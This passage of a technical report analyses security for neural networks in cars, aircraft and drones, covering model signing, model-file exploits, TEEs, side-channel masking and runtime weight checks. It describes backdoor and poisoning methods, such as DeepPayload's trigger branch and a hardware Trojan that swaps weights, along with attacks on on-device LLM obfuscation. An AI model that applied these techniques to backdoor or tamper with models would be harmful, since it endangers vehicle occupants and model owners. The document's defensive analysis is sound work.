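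The manual procedure also limits the damage because a mechanic has to visit each aircraft. But this helps less if the attacker alters the file in the airline's library, since mechanics may use that file to update the whole fleet.

### What a signature does and does not show

A valid signature shows only that the model file has not changed since it was signed, and only as long as the signing key is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI stresses that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data.

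A poisoned model can still carry a valid signature. In the best-known form of poisoning, an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training pictures and changes their labels, for example by putting a yellow square on stop signs and labelling them as priority signs. The network learns this false rule, called a backdoor, along with the real ones. When the carmaker signs the model, the signature covers the backdoor too, so the model passes every later signature check.

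The Coalition for Secure AI suggests signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because a malicious insider could change it in between. The developer can also sign statements about the training data, the process and test results. These statements help investigators trace a problem, but an accurate record of which dataset a company used does not show that the dataset was clean.

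#### The OpenSSF specification

A model often consists of several files, such as weights and settings. If a developer signs them separately, someone could combine files from different versions. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format that prevents this, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signer lists all the files with their hashes and signs the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

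Adoption of model signing has started with the catalogues from which developers download models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says Google's Kaggle has also built in the signing format. A drone maker that starts from a signed public model can use the signature to check that nobody has replaced it.

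The format protects a model for only part of its route to a vehicle. It accepts many kinds of keys, including ones that nobody else has vouched for, so an attacker can also produce a valid signature, and the recipient has to decide whose signatures to trust. Quantising and compiling a model produces new files, which need a new signature. The format has no equivalent of Uptane's release counter. A carmaker could use the format to protect models up to the build stage, and an update system such as Uptane after that.

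Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a signing tool that can use short-lived certificates and a public log. If a rogue employee signs a model, the company has a chance to notice the entry in the log. Carmakers may not want to disclose every internal release, but the specification also allows private logs.

### Adding a backdoor to a finished model

An attacker does not need the training data to add a backdoor. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, inserted one into compiled models taken from Android apps. They left the original network's weights alone and added a small second network beside it, which looks for the trigger in the same picture. The combined model calculates

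output = m × attacker's answer + (1 − m) × original answer,

where m is 1 if the small network finds the trigger and 0 if it does not. An ordinary picture therefore gets the original answer, and a picture with the trigger gets whatever the attacker chose.

The small network had 30,625 parameters. Li and colleagues trained it with five photographs of each trigger, which they pasted into thousands of public pictures at different sizes and angles. They asked 30 people to take 12 photographs each, with and without a trigger. The backdoor detected a warning icon on a phone screen in 89.3 per cent of the pictures that contained it, but a handwritten letter T in only 58.1 per cent. The abstract's success rate of 93.5 per cent for the icon also counts pictures without the trigger that the network correctly ignored.

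In five well-known image networks, the extra branch added less than two milliseconds per picture and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. Both changes would be hard to notice in use. But anyone who compared the altered network's structure with the original would easily see the branch.

Li and colleagues tried the attack on 116 apps, and 54 of them ran normally with the altered model. The attack failed on another 34 because they detected the repackaging, for example by checking the developer's signature. Most of the other failures were compatibility problems that an attacker could fix. The experiment is five years old and involved no vehicles, but in vehicles too, the attack is simple if a device loads any model it finds, and an effective signature check stops it.

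### A Trojan inside the accelerator

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious circuit in a chip. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built one that replaces a few weights as they enter the accelerator. The model file is unchanged, so checking its signature or hash does not detect the replacement.

The accelerator's designer does not know which models its customers will run years later. The researchers therefore made the Trojan programmable and divided the attack into four stages:

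1. A malicious designer, supplier or factory adds the circuit to the accelerator. It does nothing yet.
2. Once the chip is in use, an attacker copies the model from a device and calculates which weights to change.
3. The attacker loads the changed weights into the Trojan, for example in a workshop or through an update.
4. When the target model runs, the Trojan recognises the memory addresses of the chosen weights and swaps in the changed ones.

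Different people could carry out these stages without knowing the details of each other's work. The second stage gives an attacker another reason to steal a model.

#### Why fewer changes are not always better

The Trojan has little memory, so the attacker wants to change as few weights as possible. Before quantisation, one method made the backdoor work in 90 per cent of cases by changing two weights, but the changes were very large. Such large changes are a problem because the largest and smallest weights determine the quantisation step size.

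For example, if all the weights lie between −1 and 1, dividing the range into 255 steps gives a step size of about 0.008, and a weight of 0.5 is 64 steps from zero. If the attacker raises a single weight to 10, the step size grows to about 0.043 and the weight of 0.5 is only 12 steps from zero, so almost every stored number changes. In the experiment, two changed weights became 43,739 changed values after quantisation, far too many for the Trojan. Another method avoided the problem by using seven smaller changes.

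#### Results on traffic signs

Warnecke and colleagues tested the Trojan in a commercial Xilinx accelerator design on an FPGA board. The network recognised German traffic signs, and the backdoor was meant to make it classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. They needed only 30 photographs of stop signs, which they took themselves, and no training data.

With 30 changed weights, the backdoor worked in 78.15 per cent of cases. Changing more weights raised this to about 83 per cent. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at around 94 per cent, the same as the unaltered quantised network's. According to the abstract, the Trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24 per cent and added no delay.

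The 30 changed weights are described as 0.069 per cent of the parameters, which matches their share of the roughly 44,000 weights in the network's last layer. They make up a much smaller share of the whole network.

These tests used only stored pictures. The trigger took up a quarter of the picture's width and height, so a real sticker would be conspicuous. Commercial systems often keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so a success rate of 78 per cent per picture may not be enough to hide a stop sign from a moving car.

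The researchers also had an easier job than a real attacker would, because they could insert the Trojan and its weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. In a chip with fixed circuits, the attacker would have to add the Trojan before production, along with a hidden way to program it. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and large corporations. No public example of such a Trojan in a vehicle's accelerator is known, but finding one would require imaging the chip layer by layer and understanding an unfamiliar circuit.

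A manufacturer could run the same quantised model in ordinary software and compare its outputs with the accelerator's. This would expose the Trojan if the test pictures happened to include something close to the trigger. Changing the order in which the weights enter the chip could stop the Trojan from finding its targets, though it would not reveal the Trojan.

### Model files that run code

Loading a malicious model file can sometimes give an attacker control of the computer, as well as a model that gives wrong answers. Python's pickle format, which many developers have used for models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and in an untrusted file these instructions can call other programs. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule an organisation might adopt.

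Safer loading settings can also fail. In 2025, the developers of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a file run code even when the user had chosen to load only weights. PyTorch mostly runs on development computers, so such a flaw is more likely to give an attacker access to the carmaker's build system than to a car. The build system may be the better target, because the attacker could alter models there before anyone signs them.

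The software that runs models on small devices has also had flaws. In 2020, Google's TensorFlow project disclosed CVE-2020-15211, which let a specially made TensorFlow Lite file read and write outside the memory intended for it. Nvidia's TensorRT can include executable code in some compiled model files, and it loads those files only if the developer explicitly marks them as trustworthy.

An attacker can exploit flaws in the model loader only if a malicious file reaches it. A vehicle should therefore check a model file's signature before parsing the file. No published attack appears to have taken over a driving computer through a model file.

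### How far remote attackers have got

Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest in Tokyo, gives a good idea of which parts of cars skilled researchers can break into. Participants win prizes for demonstrating previously unknown flaws. They demonstrated 39 in the first two days of the 2025 contest (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*) and 76 in three days in 2026, when prizes totaled $1,047,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*).

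These numbers are weak evidence about the security of driving computers. Help Net Security's *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive* (2026) describes successful attacks on infotainment systems and charging equipment, and the final day's entries were of the same kinds. The most relevant entry was the Tesla one, in which the Synacktiv team gained administrator rights on the infotainment computer through USB, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Infotainment Hacked as Pwn2Own Automotive Finds 37 Zero‑Days on Day 1*. An attacker using this method would need access to the car's interior and would still have to get from the infotainment computer to Autopilot.

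VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* concludes that cyber risk now extends across the whole automotive ecosystem. VicOne has an interest in this conclusion because it sells car security products and co-hosts the contest. The contest results support the conclusion for chargers and infotainment, but none of the entries described here reached a driving computer.

In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment unit over the mobile network. They then installed altered firmware on a chip that connected the unit to the car's internal network, which let them interfere with the transmission, brakes and steering. The chip did not require signed firmware, so a signature check could have blocked this step. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had no neural network, but a similar weakness in a newer car could give an attacker access to one.

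At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, Keen Lab described remotely compromising a Tesla's gateway and then its Autopilot computer. With that much control, an intruder could try to replace a model, although the lab is not known to have done so. The attack shows that a production car has had a remote route to its driving computer, but Tesla has since fixed the flaws, and such a route may not exist today.

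Attackers can also target a carmaker's servers. In 2024, researchers including Sam Curry disclosed flaws in a Kia website that let them locate, unlock and start a car if they knew its licence plate. They used functions that Kia already offered to owners and did not touch any driving software. An update server is a more dangerous target because it delivers driving software, which is why Uptane is designed on the assumption that attackers will sometimes break into one.

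### Separate networks in aircraft

Airliners usually have three groups of networks. One controls the aircraft, one handles airline work such as maintenance data, and one serves the passengers. The cabin screens may need the aircraft's position for a moving map, but the passenger network should not be able to send commands to the flight controls.

On many older aircraft, this separation is partly physical. Their standard data connection, ARINC 429, has one sender on each line, so a receiving device cannot reply on it. On newer aircraft, the groups share more network equipment, and keeping them apart depends more on filters and software. In 2008, the FAA set special conditions for the Boeing 787 because its design allowed new kinds of connections between these networks.

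In 2019, Ruben Santamarta of the security company IOActive examined software for the Boeing 787 that he had found on an unprotected Boeing server. He reported flaws in a system on the airline's network and argued that an attacker might use them to get closer to the flight controls. Boeing replied that its own tests had confirmed that other protections would prevent this. Santamarta showed that the software contained flaws, but without an aircraft to test on, he could not show that anyone could reach the avionics through them.

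For a neural network in the cockpit, the airline's onboard network is probably a greater concern than the passengers' network. Mechanics may use the airline's network to store and load software, so an attacker there could try to alter a model before it reaches the avionics, without breaking into them directly.

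## Which defences keep a model secret, and what do they cost?

Encrypting a stored model adds almost no overhead while the vehicle is driving. Hiding the weights from someone who holds a probe over the chip adds much more. One such defence, which researchers added to a commercial Edge TPU, more than tripled the running time of an image network but did not fully stop the chip from leaking information.

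### Encrypted weights and the hardware key

The usual design has two keys. A random weight key encrypts the model file, and the hardware key in the main chip encrypts the weight key, so a thief who removes the flash memory can't decrypt the model. Giving each vehicle its own hardware key stops a thief from using one car's key on another, but it does less to keep the model secret. If the whole fleet runs the same model, a thief can get it by breaking into any one car.

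A designer can also tie the weight key to the start-up software. The chip combines its hardware key with a fingerprint of the program it has just loaded to calculate the key that unlocks the weights. If a thief gets an altered program past the signature check, the changed fingerprint produces a different key, and the weights stay encrypted. The method doesn't help if the genuine program has a flaw, as in Kaiser's attack on the Jetson start-up script. It also complicates updates, since each new version has a new fingerprint and needs a newly encrypted copy of the weight key.

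Decrypting a model's weights adds a small delay, and only at start-up. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) took 0.9 seconds to decrypt 8 gigabytes of language-model weights on a small Arm board. At that rate, decrypting a 100-megabyte driving model would take about 11 milliseconds.

### Making the start-up check harder to skip

A voltage fault can defeat secure boot by making the chip skip one decisive step, so designers can make the chip check more than once. In the attack on Tesla's HW4, about one attempt in 206 succeeded. If the chip made two independent checks and each required its own fault, about one attempt in 42,000 would succeed. At 33 attempts a second, the average time to success would rise from six seconds to 21 minutes. A third check would raise it to about three days.

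In practice, two checks are rarely independent, because one fault may corrupt a value that both use. Designers therefore make the checks differ and put random delays between them, so that an attacker can't predict when to cause the fault.

A glitch detector resets the chip when the supply voltage or clock leaves its permitted range. It can also slow an attacker by imposing a wait after each failed attempt. With a ten-second wait, 42,000 attempts would take almost five days. However, an oversensitive detector could reset the driving computer in response to an ordinary disturbance in the car's power supply. One solution is to use the most sensitive setting only during start-up, while the car is stationary.

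Repeated checks do not reduce the time available to process each camera frame. But a manufacturer cannot add a detector to a chip it has already sold, or add checks to code that is permanently fixed in that chip.

### Running the whole network in a TEE

Once the vehicle is running, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide the weights from an intruder who controls the main operating system. On Arm chips, the usual TEE is TrustZone, which reserves memory for trusted programs and stops the main system from reading it. These programs normally run on the general-purpose cores, without the GPU. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) report in *No Privacy Left Outside* that running a whole network this way can be up to 50 times slower.

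Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this delay in *TEE-X*, running the image network DeiT-Small on a Jetson AGX Xavier. They used processor instructions that do four multiplications at once, and they replaced most of the large grids of weights with pairs of narrower ones. For example, a layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs has 147,456 weights. Condensing the inputs into 96 numbers and then expanding these into 384 outputs requires 73,728 weights and half the multiplications. The researchers trained the narrower grids to imitate the originals and allotted more of the computation to the most sensitive layers.

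| Version | Accuracy on small pictures | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network in the TEE, not optimised | 97.29% | 4.43 s |
| With faster instructions only | 97.29% | 1.80 s |
| With narrower grids only | 96.48% | 1.77 s |
| With both | 96.48% | 1.08 s |
| On the GPU, without a TEE | 97.29% | 1.02 s |

The TEE probably slows the model more than Wilson and colleagues' table shows. They conclude that their method matches the GPU, but a GPU time of one second is suspiciously slow. DeiT-Small has about 21 million weights and, at its usual picture size, uses most of them about 200 times, which comes to roughly 4 billion multiplications. A GPU of this class can do hundreds of billions a second, so a well-tuned GPU version should be far faster. Accuracy also fell from 79.72 to 76.44 per cent on a harder test with 1,000 categories.

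The prototype also doesn't fully protect the weights. Its main operating system loads them into its own memory for the TEE to read, so an intruder with administrator rights could copy them. A product would have to keep the weights encrypted until they were inside the TEE.

Secrecy is also only a partial defence against attacks through the model's input. In tests on a larger version of the network, attacks using altered pictures succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time when the attacker had the weights and 60 per cent of the time without them.

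### Why splitting a network can leak it

A designer can keep some layers in the TEE and run the rest on the GPU, where an intruder can read them. Researchers have proposed protecting the first layers, the last layer, a random selection of layers or the largest 1 per cent of weights by magnitude. Each method assumes that the exposed part reveals little about the private model.

Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with an attacker who also uses public information. Developers often start from a public network and train it further on their own data. The attacker finds that public network, copies the exposed layers from the device and substitutes the public network's layers for the protected ones. The attacker then briefly trains the combined model so that its layers work together, using less than 1 per cent as much data as the original training.

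When the network was split, an attacker's copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made with the whole network inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). With no protection, they were 4.24 times as accurate. For example, if full protection limited an attacker's copy to 20 per cent accuracy, a copy of the split network would reach 75 to 78 per cent, and a copy of the unprotected network would reach 85 per cent.

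Splitting a model so that only some layers run in a trusted execution environment (TEE) fails because training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so protecting a few layers leaves some of what is worth hiding exposed. The amount that had to stay in the TEE also varied between networks and datasets, so no single setting was safe for all of them.

The researchers' alternative, TEESlice, splits the model before training rather than after. It leaves the public network unchanged, adds small private layers, and trains only those layers, which stay in the TEE. The exposed part therefore contains only what was already public. Zhang and colleagues report the same security as full protection, no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier splitting methods. A carmaker could use TEESlice for a new model based on a public one, but would have to retrain an existing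 model.

### Disguising the weights for the GPU

The TEE can also disguise the weights before sending them to the GPU. Suppose a layer has two columns of weights, (2, 1) and (5, 3), and the inputs are 3 and 4. The correct outputs are 10 and 27. The TEE multiplies the first column by 3, swaps the columns and sends (5, 3) and (6, 3) to the GPU. The GPU returns 27 and 30. The TEE swaps these back and divides the 30 by 3 to get 10 and 27.

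This method requires little computation in the TEE, but it hides the weights poorly because (6, 3) has the same two-to-one ratio as (2, 1). If the public network contains a column close to (2, 1), the attacker can match it to (6, 3) and undo the change.

Adding a completely random number to every weight would hide the weights much better. But the TEE would then have to calculate how these numbers had changed the layer's output, which takes as much arithmetic as computing the original layer. Practical schemes therefore use random numbers with a simple structure, and attackers can exploit that structure.

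*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that several published schemes, including ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, share this weakness. The paper's attack compares disguised versions recorded at different times, removes most of the disguise and trains away the rest. It worked on language models and on an image network. The researchers also propose a stronger disguise, but tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim it is secure in general.

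*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another attack on ArrowCloak. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on schemes that save time by preparing their random numbers in advance. The attack combines the results of several queries.

Disguising a model also slows it down. *Amulet* (2025) reports running 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected GPU. In *MirageNet* (2026), the protected system processed 28% fewer images per second than its baseline, which already combined a TEE with a GPU. An older scheme, GroupCover, processed 44% fewer. For a carmaker, this slowdown looks hard to justify when the next attack may defeat the method.

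### Giving the TEE an accelerator

A better solution is to let the TEE control the accelerator, so that nobody has to split or disguise the network. Sharing the accelerator with ordinary programs is then difficult. On the board Wang and colleagues used, a simple handover took 32 milliseconds, mainly because the system had to set up the accelerator's power and clock management again.

The researchers left that management to the main operating system and put only a small driver in the TEE, with about 1,000 lines of code instead of an estimated 60,000. This driver takes control of the accelerator for each protected job. Compared with a similar system without a TEE, the delay before a language model's first word rose by 5.2 to 28.3 per cent, and the rate at which it produced later words fell by 1.3 to 4.9 per cent.

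The second range fits a driving network better, because the network runs continuously with its weights already in memory. An accelerator reserved for driving would not need a handover. Carmakers can build something similar into a production chip, as Tesla did with HW4, whose accelerator has its own secure memory.

### Encrypting the working memory

TrustZone does not encrypt working memory, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who taps the connection between the processor and its memory could therefore read the weights. A circuit on the chip can prevent this by encrypting all data on its way out and decrypting it on its way in.

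This needs dedicated hardware. At the file-decryption speed Wang and colleagues measured, software would take about 5.6 milliseconds to decrypt 50 megabytes of weights. Decrypting them for every frame would use a sixth of the time available. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* notes that newer designs, such as Nvidia's Hopper server GPUs and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, are beginning to make it practical to protect whole large models. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) evaluated the Arm design for models on users' own devices.

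Even perfect encryption does not hide which memory addresses the chip uses. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker watches for an accelerator to write a block of data and then read it back. This marks the end of one layer and the start of the next, and the sizes of the blocks reveal the sizes of the layers. For AlexNet, an early image network, the attack narrowed the possible architectures to 24.

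#### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, they placed an inexpensive circuit between the processor and its memory modules. The attacks worked because the TEEs always encrypted the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. With WireTap and TEE.fail, they recovered attestation keys, which a server uses to prove that it is running a genuine TEE.

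These attacks do not show that a thief can read a car's weights in the same way. Weights stay the same from frame to frame, so an observer would see the same unreadable data each time. It is also easy to insert a circuit into a server's memory sockets, whereas embedded memory is usually soldered to the board and sometimes mounted directly on top of the processor.

Theft of attestation keys is a more realistic concern. If a carmaker's server sends weights to any computer that can prove it is genuine, a thief with a stolen key could request them. Many embedded chips also do not encrypt their memory, so an attacker who manages to tap the memory connection could read the data without having to decrypt it.

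### Masking and shuffling

Encryption and TEEs offer little protection against a probe, because the chip still multiplies by the real weights. With masking, the chip instead splits each weight into random parts, called shares, and processes them separately.

Suppose the weight is 80 and the input is 3. The chip picks a random number, say 37, and splits the weight into two shares, 37 and 43. It calculates 3 × 37 = 111 and 3 × 43 = 129, which add up to 240, or 3 × 80. For the next frame, the shares might be 200 and −120. In a real design, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so each share is equally likely to have any value. A measurement that depends on only one share then reveals nothing about the weight.

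To defeat masking, the attacker has to combine measurements of both shares from the same run, and the noise in both makes the attack much harder. By a rough estimate, an attack that needed 300,000 recordings without masking could need billions with it.

The first layer needs two multiplications for each original one. In later layers, the inputs are also in shares, so there are four:

(a₁ + a₂) × (w₁ + w₂) = a₁w₁ + a₁w₂ + a₂w₁ + a₂w₂.

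The step that replaces negative results with zero is harder still. If the shares of a sum are 111 and −150, the sum is −39 and the result should be zero, but neither share alone is enough to determine this. The chip must find the sign without combining the shares, which takes extra circuits or many extra instructions.

Shuffling is a simpler defence in which the chip does the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know when it uses a particular weight. With 27 weights in a filter, the right one comes up at a given moment once in 27 runs on average. The correlation falls to about a twenty-seventh of its original value, and the number of recordings needed rises by a factor of about 27², or 729. An attacker who adds up the signal from all 27 moments can reduce this factor to about 27.

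Horvath and colleagues warn that the loss of speed may rule out such defences in real-time systems. They also suggest a change with less overhead for 16-bit networks: starting each running total from the bias instead of zero. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of possibilities from 65,536 to about 4 billion. This does not work for 8-bit networks on the Jetson, because their biases are in a different number format from the running totals.

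Manufacturers can also cover the chip with metal shielding or add a circuit that produces electrical noise. Shielding causes hardly any delay, but an owner can remove it. The noise circuit uses extra power, and an attacker can average out the noise by taking more recordings.

### Adding protection to an existing Edge TPU

Masking and shuffling are hard to add to a chip already on sale because accelerators do many multiplications at once, in an order users can't change. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind TPUXtract, describes a way around this for the same Google chip. The method changes how the network is trained and leaves the hardware alone.

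One defence is to train several versions of each protected layer and choose one at random for every picture. Any version of one layer works with any version of the next, so a network with ten layers and two versions of each has 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible combinations. An extra term in the training loss pushes the versions' weights apart, because near-identical weights would leak almost the same signal.

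The Edge TPU can't execute conditional instructions such as "if the random number is 2, use version 2". For convolutional layers, it therefore computes every version, multiplies the chosen result by one and the others by zero, and adds them up. This wastes most of the computation and accounts for much of the defence's overhead.

| Network | Protected layers and versions | Time per picture | Model size | Accuracy |
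|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | Both layers, 2 versions | 2.2 → 7.5 ms | 0.49 → 1.11 MB | 96.6 → 97.2% |
| Small dense network | Both layers, 8 versions | 2.2 → 11.3 ms | 0.49 → 2.10 MB | 96.6 → 96.1% |
| Small convolutional network | All layers, 2 versions | 2.2 → 5.7 ms | 1.13 → 2.33 MB | 72.4 → 71.9% |
| EfficientNet | First two layers, 3 versions | 19.5 → 62.0 ms | 5.46 → 5.69 MB | 87.4 → 87.1% |

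Kurian and colleagues measured the leakage with a statistical test that compares recordings made with one fixed input and recordings made with random inputs:

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(σ₁² ÷ N₁ + σ₂² ÷ N₂).

μ is the average signal in each group, σ² is its variance and N is the number of recordings. A value of t above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. Switching between versions increases the variance and so reduces t.

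In EfficientNet, the highest t value in the leakage test fell by 71.4 per cent in the first layer and 48.8 per cent in the second. Because t grows with the square root of the number of recordings, an attacker could make up for this with about 12 times as many recordings for the first layer and four times as many for the second. These multiples are rough because the researchers tested for leakage and did not try to extract the weights. Still, the extra recording may not be much of an obstacle for someone who can leave a board recording for weeks.

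In the small dense network with two versions, t fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer but only from 155 to 152 in the first, where the signal depends strongly on the input. With eight very different versions, most of the second layer fell below 4.5, but the first still reached 42. However, the researchers used 20,000 recordings for that test and 100,000 for the others. With five times as many recordings, a value of 4.5 would rise to about 10.

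Adding more versions has limited value. According to the researchers' formula, the extra variance is proportional to

(V − 1) ÷ V × d²,

where V is the number of versions and d is the distance between the two most similar ones. Going from two versions to eight raises the first part only from 0.5 to 0.875, and in the experiments d shrank as the number of versions grew. It therefore seems better to make a few versions very different than to add more of them.

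### Limiting temperature and power readings

Making the chip's temperature, clock and power readings less precise is cheap, but thermal control needs accurate ones.

On their workstation, Aaryan and Zhou found that strong random noise in the temperature readings raised the typical error of a temperature prediction from 2.93 to 10.02 °C but hardly hindered the classifier that identified the running program. Adding noise at the sensor would therefore endanger the chip and hide very little.

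Rounding temperatures, providing fewer readings and withholding GPU power data together left the prediction error at only 3.37 °C, but the classifier still worked fairly well. Aaryan and Zhou recommend listing every reading on the chip and deciding which programs may see it, how often and how precisely. These rules add no arithmetic to the driving network, but a program can still extract some information from coarse readings over time.

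### Erasing the keys on capture

A drone maker has to assume that some of its products will end up in an opponent's laboratory. A tamper-sensing circuit can detect an opened case, a broken wire mesh around the electronics or an unusual temperature, and then erase the key to the encrypted model, which stays on the device. Erasing the key is much faster than erasing the model, because a key is typically only 32 bytes long. The device must also clear any decrypted weights from working memory.

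US Department of Defense policy describes anti-tamper measures as engineering that prevents or delays the exploitation of critical technology in the department's own weapons and in exported ones. Delay is a more realistic aim than prevention, because a laboratory that captures several identical drones can sacrifice some to learn how the tamper sensors work. The sensors also need power, so a key in permanent memory may survive if the battery fails before the tamper circuit can erase it. Keeping the key in memory that loses its contents without power avoids this, but then a flat battery makes the drone unusable until someone reloads the key.

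Drone makers say more in public about encryption than about erasure. Parrot, for example, advertises that its ANAFI USA can encrypt the photographs and videos on its memory card. That claim does not cover how the drone stores its neural networks or whether it erases keys after a crash.

A false trigger in flight could be dangerous. If a sensor triggered falsely once in a million flight hours, and 10,000 drones each flew 500 hours, about five would erase their keys by mistake. A drone that erases only the key can keep running its networks on the weights in memory until the next restart, but one that also clears the memory loses its perception at once.

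Designers can require two signs of capture, such as an opened case and a long period without movement, before a drone erases its decrypted weights. Losing the radio link should not be enough, because an opponent could then disable the drone with a jammer. Erasing decrypted weights while a car or crewed aircraft is moving would be hard to justify, since the danger to the people on board outweighs the value of the secret.

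### Proving theft afterwards

A watermark helps a model's owner show that a rival's model is a copy, but it does not prevent copying. One common method works like a harmless backdoor. The developer trains the network to give arbitrary, secret labels to a few unusual pictures. With ten possible labels, the probability that an unrelated model would match the labels on 20 such pictures is about 10⁻²⁰.

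This kind of watermark survives if the thief reorders or rescales the weights, because it depends only on the network's answers. Further training may weaken it. To check for the watermark, the owner has to be able to send pictures to the suspected copy. The watermark adds no running time. A carmaker might use it in court against a competitor, but it is of little use against a hostile army.

### What fits into 33 milliseconds

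The table compares what each defence protects against and the overhead it adds. Several of the overhead figures come from language models or small image networks, so they are only a guide for driving networks.

| Defence | Attack it answers | What remains exposed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file with hardware key | Reading the flash storage | Weights and keys after decryption | About 0.1 s per gigabyte at start-up |
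| Repeated checks and glitch detector | Voltage faults at start-up | Software flaws, emissions | No time per frame; possible false resets |
| Whole network in a TEE without an accelerator | Intruder with administrator rights | Emissions, unencrypted memory | Up to 50 times slower |
| Disguised weights on the GPU | Intruder with administrator rights, in part | Much of the model, if the disguise fails | 2.8 to 4.8 times slower in *Amulet* |
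| TEE with an accelerator | Intruder with administrator rights | Emissions, unencrypted memory | 1.3 to 4.9% slower after the first word |
| Memory encryption | Tapping the memory connection | Addresses, emissions | Dedicated circuits |
| Masking with two shares | Correlation analysis | Architecture; weights, with far more recordings | Two to four times the multiplications |
| Shuffling | Correlation analysis | Weights, with more recordings | Suitable hardware, some delay |
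| Random layer versions | Correlation analysis | First layer in particular | 2.6 to 5.6 times slower |
| Coarser readings | Programs on the same chip | Remaining readings, thermal interrupts | Less information for fault diagnosis |
| Key erasure | Laboratory study after capture | The model, if the sensors fail | Possible loss of the model in flight |
| Watermark | None; helps prove theft | The whole model | Extra training |

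At 30 frames a second, all the work on each frame must finish within 33.3 milliseconds. If the unprotected network takes 20 milliseconds and the rest of the work takes 5, a defence can slow the network by a factor of at most (33.3 − 5) ÷ 20, or about 1.4.

| Defence | Calculation in milliseconds | Total | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypting the file at start-up | 20 + 5 | 25 ms | Yes |
| TEE with an accelerator, 4.9% lower speed | 20 ÷ 0.951 + 5 | 26 ms | Yes |
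| Disguise as in *MirageNet* | 20 ÷ 0.72 + 5 | 33 ms | Barely, if the 20 ms already include a TEE |
| Simple accelerator handover for each frame | 20 + 32 + 5 | 57 ms | No |
| Disguise as in *Amulet* | 20 × 2.8 to 4.8 + 5 | 61 to 101 ms | No |
| Random layer versions, as measured on EfficientNet | 62 + 5 | 67 ms | No |
| Whole network in a TEE, 50 times slower | 20 × 50 + 5 | 1,005 ms | No |

A second Edge TPU could take every other frame, so that the two chips together process about 32 frames a second for roughly twice the power. But each result would still arrive 62 milliseconds after its frame instead of 19.5, and a car at 100 km/h would travel 1.7 metres in that time instead of about half a metre. The delay would matter less for a network that monitors the driver for tiredness, which could also run on fewer frames a second.

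## How can an altered model be detected in operation, and what should the vehicle do then?

A vehicle can detect changed weights by checking them repeatedly while the network runs. Several published methods do this and add a few per cent to computing time. They miss attacks that do not change the weights, and some check only the weights that earlier attacks targeted. Responding to an alarm is harder than raising it, because a car in traffic cannot safely switch off its perception system.

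### Checking again after start-up

A signature check at start-up shows that the model file was intact when the computer read it. The loader then copies the weights to working memory, where they may stay for hours without another check. If a bit flips ten minutes into an hour's drive, the network processes the remaining 90,000 frames with the wrong weight.

The computer can detect an altered model by hashing the weights in memory at intervals and comparing the result with a reference value. Hashing a 100-megabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes 50 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames. If the designer allows 5 per cent of the time between frames for checking, the computer can hash 3.3 megabytes per frame. A full pass then takes 30 frames, or one second, in which a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 30 metres.

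Checking the most sensitive layers more often shortens the delay in detecting changes to them. The table gives the longest time before the check reaches a changed weight if these layers take up 10 of the 100 megabytes.

| Use of the checking time | Critical layers (10 MB) | Other layers (90 MB) |
|---|---|---|
| All layers in turn | 1 s, 30 m | 1 s, 30 m |
| Half for the critical layers | 0.2 s, 6 m | 1.8 s, 54 m |
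| All for the critical layers | 0.1 s, 3 m | Never |

The computer should check biases on a separate schedule, because CoarseHammer can ruin a network by flipping a few of their bits. In the six image and speech networks that Abumandour and colleagues studied, the 8-bit weights held between 90.3 and 99.8 per cent of all parameter bits, so the biases and other high-precision numbers were a small share. If they take up 1 of the 100 megabytes, the computer can hash them in half a millisecond for every frame and use the remaining checking time to cover the other 99 megabytes every 1.4 seconds.

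The reference values must be stored where an attacker can't change them, for example in memory inside the chip. The check must also read the same copy of the weights that the accelerator uses, because a processor that hashed an older copy in its own cache would not detect the alteration.

### Checksums over groups of weights

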